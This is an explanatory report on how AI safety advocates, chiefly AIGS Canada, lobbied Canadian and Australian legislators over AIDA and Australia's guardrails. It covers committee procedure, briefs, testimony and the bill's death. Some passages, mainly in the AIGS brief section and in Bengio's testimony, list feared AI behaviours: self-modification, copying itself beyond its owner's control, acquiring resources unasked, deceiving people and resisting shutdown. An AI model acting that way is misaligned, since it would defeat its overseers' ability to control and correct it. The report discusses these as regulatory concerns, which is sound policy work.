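# AI safety advocacy to legislators in Canada and Australia

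## How AI law is made in Ottawa and Canberra, and who tries to shape it

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the possibility that humans lose control of it. They have been trying to influence federal legislators in Canada and Australia since 2022, when the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27. The bill died in January 2025 without passing, and Canadian advocates have since put much of their effort into meeting members of Parliament (MPs) and senators. In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten binding duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It dropped them in 2025. Advocates there responded to government consultations, published open letters and scored election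 candidates. In 2026, the government announced a plan for binding rules on the companies that build the most capable AI.

Both countries are federations with Westminster-style governments, whose ministers sit in parliament and stay in office only while the lower house supports them. Neither country is home to the largest AI developers, which are mostly American and Chinese.

### Risky uses and frontier models

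A government that wants to regulate AI has to decide what triggers legal duties, and most early proposals chose how the system is used. Such a law lists settings where a wrong answer hurts people, such as hiring, lending, policing or medical diagnosis. Anyone who builds or runs an AI system in one of those settings has to test it, keep records and let a human overrule it. These duties don't depend on how capable the system is, so a crude scoring formula that rejects job applicants is covered, while a highly capable chatbot may not be if nobody has yet put it to a listed use.

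The alternative is to attach the duties to the model itself. People can put a general-purpose model to many uses, including some its developer never planned, and frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. A law on frontier AI covers models based on what they can do or how much computing power was used to train them. It requires the developer to look for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft and report serious accidents, possibly before any customer has used it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines both approaches. It lists high-risk uses, and it separately presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

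There is a decent case for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Most documented harm so far happened in particular settings, which the regulators of banks or hospitals already know. AI safety advocates reply that the harms they fear aren't tied to a particular use. A model that can help someone break into a power company's network is dangerous wherever it runs, and nobody will declare that they intend to use it for a cyberattack. A model could also escape human control inside the developer's own laboratory, before there is any use to regulate. But regulating models has problems too. A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as engineers learn to build equally capable models with less of it, and the Canadian and Australian governments have little power over a company in San Francisco beyond setting conditions for selling in their markets.

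Both governments began by planning to regulate AI according to how it is used. Canada's AIDA would have placed duties on "high-impact systems", and Australia's guardrails would have applied to "high-risk AI". Both then had to decide how to treat general-purpose models.

### Who does the lobbying

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) is a nonpartisan not-for-profit that, according to AIGS Canada's *Who we are*, is funded by donations from individual Canadians. It concentrates on smarter-than-human AI, the area that government most overlooks, according to AIGS Canada's *Volunteering*. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site used by many people who worry about AI risk), dates the launch to 2022, while Tessari L'Allié and Gibney (2023) announced the not-for-profit on 1 April 2023 in *AIGS Canada Announces The Launch Of Its Not-For-Profit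 To Advance AI Governance*.

ControlAI is a London-based non-profit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. It mainly works by meeting legislators privately, at its own request, to explain the danger and then invite them to back its position in public.

Good Ancestors is an Australian charity that works on policy for catastrophic risks and the interests of future generations. It runs the campaign Australians for AI Safety, which organised open letters and scored candidates at the 2025 federal election.

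Rights groups are civil liberties, privacy, Indigenous, labour and consumer organisations concerned mainly with harm from AI already in use, such as face recognition by police or software that monitors workers. They include the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, Australia's Digital Rights Watch and the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada. The Assembly teaches its own advocates the stages of a bill in its *Steps in Parliamentary Lawmaking Process*.

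Business associations such as the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and the Business Council of Australia lobby on the same proposals. They generally argue that existing law already covers much of what the proposals address, and that any new duties should be narrow and match those of trading partners.

Governments have mostly had their own reasons to listen to business. According to The Philanthropist's *What non-profits need to know about AI policy-making in Canada* (2024), the Canadian government's 2024 budget set aside $2 billion for computing infrastructure and $300 million for AI start-ups and adoption. It set aside around $100 million for job losses and safety together, about 4% of the combined total.

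### A government bill in Ottawa

A Canadian government bill starts in a minister's department, long before any MP sees it. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, sets out the steps in its *Guide to Making Federal Acts and Regulations*, which is based on a 1999 cabinet directive. Officials analyse the problem, look at ways to solve it without a law and consult people with an interest in it. The minister then submits a Memorandum to Cabinet. If cabinet approves the policy, Department of Justice lawyers write the bill, and the minister who manages government business in the House of Commons must approve its introduction.

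Outsiders have the best chance of influencing a bill during the department's consultation, when nothing has been fixed yet. By the time the minister introduces the bill, the main choices have been made. The consultation is easy to miss, because planning for a session of Parliament begins up to a year ahead and officials traditionally keep draft bills in strict confidence. A minister may show a draft to outsiders only with cabinet's agreement.

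The House of Commons of Canada's *Legislative Process* describes the public stages, which come next. First reading only introduces the bill. At second reading, MPs debate its general purpose and vote on it, then send it to a committee, a small group of MPs who examine the text. The whole House can amend it again at report stage and votes on the final version at third reading. The Senate goes through similar steps. Both chambers must agree on the same wording before the governor general, who represents the Crown, gives royal assent and the bill becomes law.

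Outsiders can get a formal hearing at committee. The House of Commons of Canada's *Participate* explains that any person or organisation may submit a brief, a written statement of opinions and recommendations, and that anyone may email the committee's clerk to ask to testify. Being chosen to testify is harder. Members give the clerk lists of the witnesses they want, according to the House of Commons of Canada's guidance for witnesses, and the committee chooses largely by the type of study and the time it has. So it helps a great deal to know a member already. The committee also decides which documents to translate and distribute to its members, and few people will read a brief it doesn't distribute.

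After hearing witnesses, the committee goes through the bill clause by clause. Only committee members may propose changes, so an advocate who has drafted an amendment needs an MP on the committee to move it. The House of Commons of Canada's *Amending Bills at Committee and Report Stages* lists further limits. The vote at second reading fixes the bill's principle (its purpose) and its scope (the means it uses), and the chair rejects amendments that go against the purpose or beyond the means. The chair also rejects amendments that need new public spending, since only the government can recommend spending to the House.

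Suppose a bill covers risky uses of AI, and a group wants to add a licensing system for frontier models with a new agency to run it. The committee chair could refuse the licences as outside the bill's scope and the agency as new spending. The group would need the minister's help with at least the agency. A minister can loosen the rules on scope by sending a bill to committee before second reading, but that is also the minister's choice. The group couldn't count on trying again at report stage, because the Speaker, who presides over the House, doesn't normally select amendments that members could have moved in committee.

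Ministers control what passes mainly because they decide whether the government introduces a bill, they direct the drafters, only they can attach money to a bill, and their party's MPs nearly always vote with them. An MP outside cabinet can introduce a private member's bill, but it competes for scarce debating time and seldom becomes law.

The governing party has less control over legislation when it lacks a majority. From 2019 the Liberals needed opposition votes to pass legislation, Global News reported, and under Prime Minister Justin Trudeau compromise with other parties often shaped the result. When the opposition has the most seats on committees, it can rewrite and delay bills there, according to CFJC Today. After the 2025 election, committees had four Liberals, four Conservatives and one member of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec party, according to Narcity's *Liberals move to take control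 of House committees*.

That opening narrowed in April 2026, when three special election wins gave Mark Carney's Liberals 174 of the 343 seats (Associated Press, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney secures majority government after 3 special election wins*, 2026). Five MPs had already joined them from opposition parties. On 27 April the Liberals used their new majority to take most of the seats on committees (Narcity, *Liberals pass motion to restructure committees*, 2026). The government House leader called the change routine in a speech reproduced on openparliament.ca, and parliamentary custom gave him some support. Advocates could no longer win an amendment by persuading the opposition parties alone.

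Canada's Senate is less useful to advocates than its formal powers suggest. The governor general appoints senators on the prime minister's advice, and they may serve until they turn 75 without ever being elected. They can hold inquiries, propose amendments and introduce bills that don't spend or raise public money, but the Senate usually accepts the House's decision when the two chambers disagree. A sympathetic senator can get an idea heard and perhaps delay a bill, but has little power to force a government to change it.

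### What prorogation does

Prorogation formally ends a session of Parliament. The governor general orders it on the prime minister's advice, and neither chamber sits until the next session opens, according to the Senate of Canada's *Prorogation puts Parliament on hold*. Government bills that have not received royal assent die. Committees also cease to exist, so their unfinished studies stop.

Trudeau's announcement that he would resign led to the prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends the bills before both chambers, except private members' bills that began in the House of Commons, which have carried over from one session to the next since 2003, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Parliamentary Cycle*. The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead on the order paper as Parliament prorogued* (2025) therefore states the rule a little too broadly when it says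 that all legislation before both chambers ceased to exist. Dissolution, which ends a whole Parliament and leads to an election, kills those private members' bills as well.

A government can also revive a dead bill in a new session of the same Parliament, if the House gives unanimous consent or passes a motion to restore the bill to the stage it had reached. This was not possible in 2025 because the election campaign began before Parliament met again. MPs had approved AIDA in principle at second reading in April 2023, but it was still before a committee when the session ended, so it never came to a final vote. That makes it hard to say who was responsible for its failure, and a group that had opposed the bill could see it fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

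### A government bill in Canberra

Australian bills begin in much the same way. Cabinet or the prime minister approves a proposal, the department sends detailed instructions to government drafters, and the text stays confidential until a minister presents it. The Parliament of Australia's *Infosheet 7* lists interest groups as a source of ideas for legislation, alongside party policy, members and senators, and departments. Committees of the governing party's legislators usually examine draft bills too, so a government backbencher can influence a bill well before the public debate.

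After the minister presents and explains a bill, the House of Representatives puts off the debate, usually for several sitting days and sometimes much longer, partly to give the public time to react. A House committee may then hear witnesses and recommend changes, but unlike a Canadian committee it cannot amend the text. The House does that itself, and the minister's party normally holds a majority there. Of the 458 bills introduced in the Parliament that sat from 2022 to 2025, about 77 per cent became law.

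An Australian government usually finds it harder to pass bills through the Senate than through the House. Voters elect the Senate's 76 members, twelve from each state and two from each of two territories, by a proportional system that lets small parties and independents win seats, so a government rarely has a majority there. Labor won the House easily in May 2025 but had only 28 senators after that election, and a contested bill needs 39 votes when everyone is present. The other eleven votes have to come from the main opposition or from the crossbench, the legislators who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition. The Greens had eleven senators after that election, so their votes alone could give Labor a majority.

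In Australia, a crossbench senator whom advocates have persuaded can ask for something in return for a vote, which a Canadian senator can seldom do. The Senate can also send a bill to one of its committees for a public inquiry, where outsiders can make their case. The Parliamentary Education Office's *The usual path of a bill* lists this stage as optional. The Senate, like the House of Representatives, can also veto most of the detailed rules that ministers make under an existing act. But the crossbench cannot make a government legislate. The mandatory guardrails never became a bill, so the Senate had nothing to amend or delay.

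Prorogation also ends unfinished business in Australia, but a chamber can revive a lapsed bill by resolution under conditions set out in the Parliament of Australia's *Lapsed bills*.

### Submissions, briefings and public pressure

Written submissions are the easiest form of advocacy, because an advocate can answer a department's consultation or send a brief to a committee without having any contacts. Australians mostly call both kinds of document submissions. They are also the easiest to check afterwards, since anyone can compare a published request with the text the government later produced. A match is still weak proof of influence, because dozens of groups may have asked for the same thing, or officials may have intended it all along.

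A briefing is a private meeting in which an advocate explains an issue to a legislator or their staff. These meetings go on constantly alongside formal hearings, according to *Testifying before parliamentary committees*, an undated guide for Canadian witnesses. They suit a subject that most legislators have never studied, and an MP who has been briefed may later move an amendment or put a witness's name on the list. Briefings are hard to assess because outsiders rarely learn what was said, and the fullest account usually comes from the group that asked for the meeting. Legislators can also express polite concern without acting on it. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* acknowledges that growing numbers of parliamentarians and officials had attended briefings on superintelligence and expressed sincere concern, but that it had yet to become a political priority in Ottawa.

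Some experts advise the government at its invitation, so they don't need to ask for a meeting. In February 2025 the Canadian government set up a group to advise it and its AI safety institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, a page from the federal industry department (ISED), lists the chair as Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on catastrophic risk. Such advisers can reach officials while policy is still undecided.

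Public pressure relies on legislators' wish to keep their seats. Its tools include open letters, messages from constituents, petitions and published scorecards of candidates' promises. According to *Guidelines for submitting petitions* by Michael Chong, a sitting MP, a paper petition to the Canadian House of Commons needs only 25 signatures and an MP willing to present it. But an MP who receives three letters about AI and three hundred about housing will conclude that constituents care more about housing. Scorecards also depend on public interest, since a candidate who ignores the questionnaire loses nothing unless voters hear about it and care.

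## The attempt to amend Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, introduced AIDA in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bill suited the AI that businesses were then buying, which mostly did one job, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. By autumn 2023, when the House industry committee was hearing witnesses, millions of people were using general-purpose models, for which the bill had no specific rules. Safety advocates wanted to amend the bill rather than defeat it. Champagne was also ready to change it, so it is hard to tell how much difference the advocates made.

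### The bill as introduced

AIDA would have covered anyone who designed, developed or supplied an AI system, or managed its operations, in the course of trade between provinces or countries. It was limited to such trade because, under the constitution, Parliament can regulate commerce across borders, while the provinces control most commerce within their own borders. The act would have exempted federal institutions, as well as products under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the intelligence agencies.

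Most of the duties applied only to "high-impact systems". The people responsible for such a system would have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that their precautions worked, publish a plain description of the system and tell the minister about serious harm. The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to regulations, which cabinet makes without another vote in Parliament, so MPs had to consider the duties without knowing who would have to follow them.

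The Act defined "harm" as harm to an individual's body, mind, property or finances. Critics quoted in The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* objected that this left out harm to groups and to society. Some people who worried about advanced AI made the same complaint, because a manipulated election may not harm any particular voter.

The minister would have enforced the law himself. He could have demanded records, ordered audits and shut down a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. He could also have named an official in his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), as AI and Data Commissioner, mainly to assist him. ISED is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow.

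A court could have fined a company that broke the main duties up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was larger. Cabinet could also have set up administrative penalties, which don't need a trial. It would have been a separate crime to supply an AI system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about whether it would, if the harm then happened. This would not have covered a laboratory that built a dangerous model but did not supply it to others. The maximum fine for this crime was $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and an individual could have gone to prison for just under five years.

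### The first brief from AIGS

On 3 November 2023, AI Governance & Safety Canada (2023) sent the committee a brief that recommended rewriting most of AIDA. In the covering letter, the group said it would set out what it thought Canadians needed, then work with MPs on the compromises. It also said that, with unlimited time, it would have advised taking AIDA out of Bill C-27 and starting again after a long consultation, as many rights groups wanted. It opposed doing so only because it thought AI was moving too fast to wait.

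The brief divided AI into four tiers of risk. "Unacceptable-risk" systems were those able to do any of a list of things, including:

- design weapons of mass destruction
- modify themselves without being told to
- copy themselves onto computers outside their owner's control
- acquire money or computing power without instructions
- deceive people in order to reach a goal
- resist being shut down

The brief put any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in the same tier, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict what such large systems will be able to do. By its estimate, that meant models somewhat larger than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time.

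The proposed amendments would have made it illegal to possess or try to obtain an unacceptable-risk system. A new commission could have lifted this moratorium case by case, once someone had shown beyond reasonable doubt that a system was safe and in the public interest. That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it's difficult to see how a developer could have met it for a system whose abilities nobody can predict, so in practice the moratorium would have been close to a ban. AIGS wanted developers to stop at the threshold where the EU's AI Act only adds duties.

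The next tier was high-risk general-purpose AI, which included models trained with more than 10^24 operations, roughly the level of the original ChatGPT. Developers would have needed a licence, available through an online form. They would also have had to assess the likely effects of their systems, report incidents, protect their models from theft, consult the public before release, and undergo audits by people trying hard to make the system fail. Single-purpose systems that make decisions about jobs or justice would have kept the duties already planned under AIDA. Everything else, such as Netflix's recommendations, would have been exempt.

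AI Governance & Safety Canada wanted the rules for general-purpose AI to begin during research and development, because a dangerous ability can appear during training and a thief can copy and spread the finished model. In its brief, the group also asked for AIDA to cover the federal government, national security bodies, political parties and open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download. The trade condition excluded much of this. As a constitutional basis for replacing that condition, the group argued that advanced AI is a new problem, unknown when Canada was founded, which the provinces can't handle separately.

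Another gap was that AIDA, as the government had explained it, would regulate complete AI systems but not the distribution of a model on its own. The brief compared this to a law on computers that exempts any computer sold without a screen and keyboard, since a user with modest skills can get a bare model running in minutes.

These measures needed a regulator, so AIGS proposed a commission of at least 50 staff, modelled on the one that oversees Canada's nuclear industry, with the power to make rules itself. The commission would have been part of ISED. In its brief, AIGS acknowledged the conflict of interest but thought no other department knew the technology sector well enough, and it proposed independent appointments to limit the problem. The commission would have needed new public money, so AIGS had to persuade the minister.

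### The minister's amendments

Champagne sent his proposed text to the committee on 28 November 2023, along with a guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It replaced the undefined idea of a high-impact system with a schedule, a list attached to the act, of seven kinds of use:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether a person gets a service, at what price and how soon
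- the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent or to judge their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices, which other rules already covered
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- police work

Cabinet could add, change or remove uses later, after considering how severe the effects were, who would suffer them and whether another law already dealt with them.

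The amendments also created a category for general-purpose systems, defined as those designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields. Before releasing one for the first time, a company would have had to assess the potential harm from any reasonably foreseeable use, put precautions in place and test them. It would also have had to include features that let humans oversee the system, and make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise AI-generated text, images, sound and video. A qualified outsider would then have checked that the company had done all this.

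After release, whoever ran the system would have had to keep looking for new risks. If they found that it had caused serious harm or that the precautions weren't working, they would have had to report to the commissioner and shut the system down until they had fixed the problem. A change that created new risks or made the precautions less effective would have made the system count as a new one, so the company would have had to begin again. A separate rule would have required AI systems of every category to identify themselves as AI if a person could mistake them for a human.

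The amendments would have moved the power to investigate from the minister to the commissioner, who was only an assistant in the original bill. The commissioner could have entered premises, copied data and tested systems. The minister could have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The commissioner would still have been an official in ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix or withdraw a system. If the minister never named a commissioner, the minister would also have held the commissioner's powers.

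The amendments narrowed AIDA in one respect. The original bill regulated the design and development of AI, among other activities. Under the new section 5.1, duties would begin only when a company put a system or model on the market or into use. The department's guide said companies would not need to show compliance during research and development, and presented this as a way to match European law. Companies wanted Canadian rules to match those of larger markets, but exempting development was the opposite of what AIGS had asked for.

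Some in industry still thought the amendments went too far. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told the committee that the high-impact category was much broader than its European equivalent. Sookman (2023) argued in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that some general-purpose systems would face heavier duties in Canada than in Europe.

### Testimony in early 2024

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AIGS, appeared before the committee on 29 January 2024. His opening statement, reproduced in AIGS Canada's *“Canada's on us” L'Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*, was mainly about AI smarter than humans because, he said, earlier witnesses had covered today's systems. He warned that such AI could be used to build weapons of mass destruction in the wrong hands, and that people would not be able to stop it if it ever came to treat them as a threat. He told MPs that many leading experts expected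 human-level AI in as little as two to five years, and that engineers at the top laboratories saw a 5 to 10% chance of it in 2024. It didn't arrive that year, but with odds that low, this doesn't show the forecast was wrong.

In his statement, Tessari L'Allié said little about the bill's clauses. He called the minister's amendments a good step, offered to comment on them if asked, and went through the five kinds of action in the group's white paper: a central AI agency, investment in research on AI governance and safety, leadership in global talks, a national conversation about AI, and legislation. Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, later quoted the first four back to him as his recommendations and asked what had come of them. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*, Tessari L'Allié saw only "baby steps", such as the creation of a Canadian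 AI safety institute. Amendments to AIDA could have delivered little of that list, so progress on it is a poor test of whether the group changed the bill.

The group's statement raised catastrophic risk with MPs, as did Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, who was on the same panel. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology* records that she urged Parliament to pass AIDA as soon as possible, but also to extend it to the "systemic and potentially catastrophic risk" from large models. She thought the amended definition of a high-impact system still covered only harm to individuals, and she wanted a compulsory registry. The previous speaker, Todd Bailey of the industry group Scale AI, had warned MPs against legislating out of fear, and Hadfield told them that her concern wasn't just fear.

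Yoshua Bengio testified by video a week later, on 5 February 2024 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024). In the spring of 2023, months before Champagne proposed any duties for general-purpose AI, he had joined other Canadian AI researchers and executives in an open letter urging Parliament to pass the bill. At the hearing, he told MPs that superhuman AI could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He argued that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than no law or a long delay.

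He asked for three changes, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*. First, he wanted a registry that would start as soon as the bill passed, because regulations under AIDA would take about two years to write. Developers would report systems above a certain level of capability to the government, along with their safety tests and security measures. Second, he wanted the high-impact categories to include threats to national security and to society, such as systems that could easily help someone design a cyberattack, deceive people as well as a human can, or copy themselves against their instructions. Third, he wanted developers to register a system and show that it was safe before they finished training it.

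Rick Perkins, a Conservative on the committee, had doubts about both the bill's scope and the rush to pass it. He said a company in his Nova Scotia riding was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams, and he worried that the rules for general-purpose systems would apply to it. They probably wouldn't have, because software that sorts shellfish isn't designed for use in many fields. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems needed the most oversight because they could be the most dangerous if misused and their effects were the hardest to foresee. He argued that stricter rules for them would also encourage developers to build specialised systems, which are safer.

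Perkins had a better point about timing. He said Parliament usually takes five to ten years to return to a subject once it has legislated, so an imperfect law could last a long time. One of his main reasons for distrusting AIDA was that it gave officials a "blank cheque" to make the important decisions by regulation. That flexibility made AIDA tolerable to Bengio, who thought a law for such a fast-moving technology would only work if regulators could change the details without going back to Parliament.

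### One request, from November to March

The first brief asked for a ban on AI that modifies itself without being told to. For example, a system asked to find a cure for a disease might change its own weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, to become more capable and make faster progress. Its owner would not have planned for the new abilities, and the safeguards built for the old version might no longer work. AI Governance & Safety Canada wanted prison sentences for anyone who possessed such a system before the new commission had found it safe.

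Under the minister's text, section 5.1 would have let a company build the same system without owing any duties while the system stayed in the laboratory. Once the company sold access to it, the company's duties would have depended on the system's purpose. If it was designed for many fields, the duties for general-purpose AI would have applied, including the assessment of foreseeable harm and the outside check. The rule on changed systems might also have covered later modifications. But if it was designed only for industrial chemistry, for example, it would have been neither general-purpose nor high-impact, since industrial chemistry wasn't one of the seven uses. Cabinet couldn't have closed this gap by adding "self-modification" to the schedule, because the amendments let it list only uses, and self-modification is an ability.

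AI Governance & Safety Canada (AIGS) returned to the problem in its second brief, *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations*, dated 1 March 2024. Its request was now much smaller, without the moratorium or the threshold of 10^25 operations. AIGS asked for the schedule to cover capabilities, such as self-modification and active deception, as well as uses. The chemistry system would then have counted as high-impact when it went on sale, so the company would have had to assess and reduce its risks and test the precautions. Bengio had asked for something very similar three and a half weeks earlier.

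Even this would not have covered a system still in the laboratory. The second brief criticised the limit in section 5.1, calling it a "key weakness" of the European law that Canada shouldn't copy, but did not include removing it among its five priorities. The bill died before the committee reached AIDA's clauses, so MPs never voted on either version of the request.

### What the amendments met

AI Governance & Safety Canada praised the minister's text overall. It said the schedule was better than the fixed tiers it had proposed, and found the duties for general-purpose AI proportionate and robust. Its other requests were less successful.

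| Request in November 2023 | Minister's text of 28 November 2023 | AIGS's position in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duties for general-purpose AI | Included | Supported |
| Impact assessments, incident reports and audits | Included, though the commissioner could order an audit only on suspicion of a breach | Supported |
| Licences for high-risk general-purpose AI | Not included | Satisfied that regulations could add them |
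| A moratorium on systems with the most dangerous capabilities | Not included | Add capabilities to the schedule |
| Duties during research and development | Rejected | Objected, but not as a separate priority |
| Coverage of models as well as systems | Included for models meant for high-impact systems | No separate request among its five priorities |
| Coverage of government, national security, political parties and open source | Not included | Repeated |
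| A commission with power to make rules | A stronger commissioner inside ISED, with cabinet still making the rules | Give the commissioner that power and add parliamentary oversight |

The group was probably too optimistic about licences. It relied on a clause requiring companies to take "all measures prescribed by regulation" before releasing a general-purpose system. But a licensing system needs someone with the power to refuse a licence, and the amendments didn't expressly give anyone that power.

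The other priorities in the second brief were more technical. One was to move the list of regulated companies into a schedule as well, so that cabinet could later add makers of AI hardware. Another was to name the person in each company who would be legally responsible, as Quebec's privacy law does. AIGS also supplied a marked-up copy of the whole bill, which it couldn't do in November because the minister's text wasn't public yet.

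### Who can take credit

The dates suggest that AIGS deserves little credit for the parts of the amendments it liked. Champagne told the committee on 26 September 2023 which areas he was considering changing, and he sent an overview on 3 October. In his November letter, he wrote that the finished amendments correspond to the areas identified in his first letter to the committee, which included high-impact systems, duties for general-purpose AI and a stronger commissioner. The first AIGS brief arrived a month after the overview and 25 days before the full text. It comments on the minister's seven categories, so AIGS already knew what he had in mind.

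There's no sign that the brief changed any of the wording in those 25 days, though it could have. The department had probably been drafting for weeks, since the committee had asked for the text on 28 September. The brief says the group had earlier contributed to ISED's round tables on a voluntary code of practice for generative AI, a consultation that AIGS Canada's *Our Work* also lists. Something its members said there may have helped persuade officials that general-purpose AI needed its own rules. But officials had plenty of other reasons to act, since ChatGPT was famous by then and Canada was negotiating a code of conduct for advanced AI with the rest of the G7.

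The government's stated reasons don't suggest much influence from safety advocates either. The guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says that commenters on the bill, whom it doesn't name, had emphasised the broad risks of general-purpose systems. Its main example of those risks is undetectable fake content and its effect on democracy. It doesn't mention AI-designed weapons, self-copying systems or loss of human control.

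AIGS was not alone in demanding a more independent regulator. Catherine Régis, a law professor who testified alongside Bengio, thought the commissioner was still too close to ISED, and Sookman had made the same complaint in December. A stronger commissioner is therefore weak evidence of any one group's influence. The proposals for a moratorium, limits on computing power and duties during development were much more distinctive. The minister adopted none of them, though adopting even one would have given AIGS a good claim to some of the credit.

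## The campaign to withdraw the Canadian bill, and its death in January 2025

While AI Governance & Safety Canada (AIGS) was asking MPs to strengthen AIDA, a larger alliance, made up mostly of rights groups, was asking them to remove it from Bill C-27 and start again. Businesses had different complaints, but by February 2024 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce also wanted more consultation before Parliament passed anything. Champagne refused to withdraw AIDA, but the bill died before the committee reached the part about AI.

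### The joint letters

In December 2023, 12 organisations and 18 individuals sent the industry committee an open letter. The organisations included the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition of 45 Canadian groups. The signatories asked MPs to separate AIDA from the privacy reforms in the rest of the bill and to hold a full public consultation on AIDA, not run by ISED alone. According to ICLMG's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation*, the minister had published 38 pages of amendments two weeks earlier, halfway through the committee's study. Many witnesses had therefore already testified on the unamended text.

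The next letter went to Champagne himself, on 24 April 2024. Its signatories asked him to withdraw AIDA, consult widely and then reintroduce it in a revised form. ICLMG's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024) lists 24 organisations and 34 individuals, at least two of whom led organisations that had also signed. The unusual mixture of signatories included Amnesty International, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), a public employees' union, a marketing trade association, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (a think tank) and the Firearms Institute for Rational Education.

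The signatories acknowledged that their objections to AIDA's content varied, but they agreed that the government had consulted them badly or not at all. An alliance like that is good at opposing a bill, but it might have struggled to agree on a replacement.

### Who the government consulted

The government said it had held more than 300 meetings about the bill. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, went through the minister's list and sent the committee his own count. According to The Hill Times' *AI bill 'democratically illegitimate' and litigation 'likely' without proper consultations*, he found 314 entries, of which 216 were meetings with business, 28 with academics and nine with civil society groups. Most of the rest were with government officials. An MP quoted the same figures for business and academics at a committee hearing, so Clement's count or a similar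 one had reached MPs.

The dates were just as damaging, because the first meeting on the list took place on 23 June 2022, a week after Champagne introduced the bill. ICLMG met an ISED official that August, but its national coordinator, Tim McSorley, told The Hill Times that he didn't count this as consultation because the bill already existed. His objection was reasonable, since Champagne had made the main choices by then.

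Ryan Turnbull, the Liberal MP who spoke for the minister on the committee, replied that the regulations would get another two years of consultation. His answer had some merit, because AIDA left so many decisions to regulations. But regulations couldn't have moved the regulator out of ISED or ended the exemption for the intelligence agencies, because the act itself would have settled both.

The Assembly of First Nations made a separate and stronger complaint in its brief to the committee, *Bill C-27* (2023). It argued that First Nations are governments with rights of their own, so inviting a few Indigenous people to a meeting of "stakeholders" doesn't count as consulting those governments. It relied on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which Canada has endorsed and passed a law to implement. Article 19 requires a state to consult Indigenous peoples through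 their own representatives, and to seek their free, prior and informed consent, before it adopts a law that may affect them.

Much of the Assembly's brief was about data sovereignty, the right of a nation to own and control data about its people, lands and resources. Under the privacy part of Bill C-27, a company could have removed the names from a set of health records, left in postal codes or First Nations registration, and used the records for internal research without consent. It might then have drawn conclusions about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. AIDA had a similar gap, because it defined harm as harm to individuals. The Assembly thought AI could also damage First Nations' cultures and security, and worsen the racial profiling their members already faced from banks, hospitals and police.

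The Assembly wrote that First Nations would probably support much of the bill, but warned that they were likely to sue if the government failed to consult them, and that a court could suspend the whole law. Karadeglija (2024), in *First Nations, Jim Balsillie slam government over lack of consultation*, reported the warning in February 2024, and Champagne promised to contact First Nations leaders. Article 19 applies before a state adopts a law, so talks at that stage could arguably still have counted if the minister was willing to change the text. The Assembly probably had more leverage than any other critic because it could have challenged the law in court after the bill passed.

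### The regulator and the missing rights

Ana Brandusescu, who researches governments' use of AI at McGill University, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA was open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. ISED would have had to both promote and regulate the industry. She gave nuclear regulators as an example of agencies in which those two roles conflict, though AIGS had used Canada's nuclear regulator as its model.

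She wanted several departments to write a new bill together, one that would cover government as well as companies and protect workers, whom AIDA didn't mention. Her main example was Sama, a company whose staff in Kenya had labelled data for Meta and OpenAI, work that she said had traumatised them. She also asked for better protection for whistleblowers, which should have appealed to safety advocates too, since a laboratory's own staff may be the first to notice a dangerous model.

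The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objected to the whole bill. It sent the committee 23 recommendations, including stronger protection for privacy and equality and stricter rules on biometric information such as face scans, according to Law360. By April 2024 the association was calling AIDA "a disaster for privacy and human rights" (CCLA, 2024).

On 1 March 2024, the last day for briefs, some of the critics repeated in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024) that the committee should remove AIDA from the bill, but they also supplied amendments in case it refused. They compared AIDA to an aircraft unfit to fly, which MPs should at least patch if they insisted on taking off. Jim Balsillie once ran the company that made the BlackBerry and later founded the Centre for Digital Rights. His co-signatories included OpenMedia, which campaigns on internet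 policy, and ICLMG.

The amendments would have:

- made the AI and Data Commissioner an independent officer of Parliament, able to take complaints from the public
- given human rights priority over commercial interests
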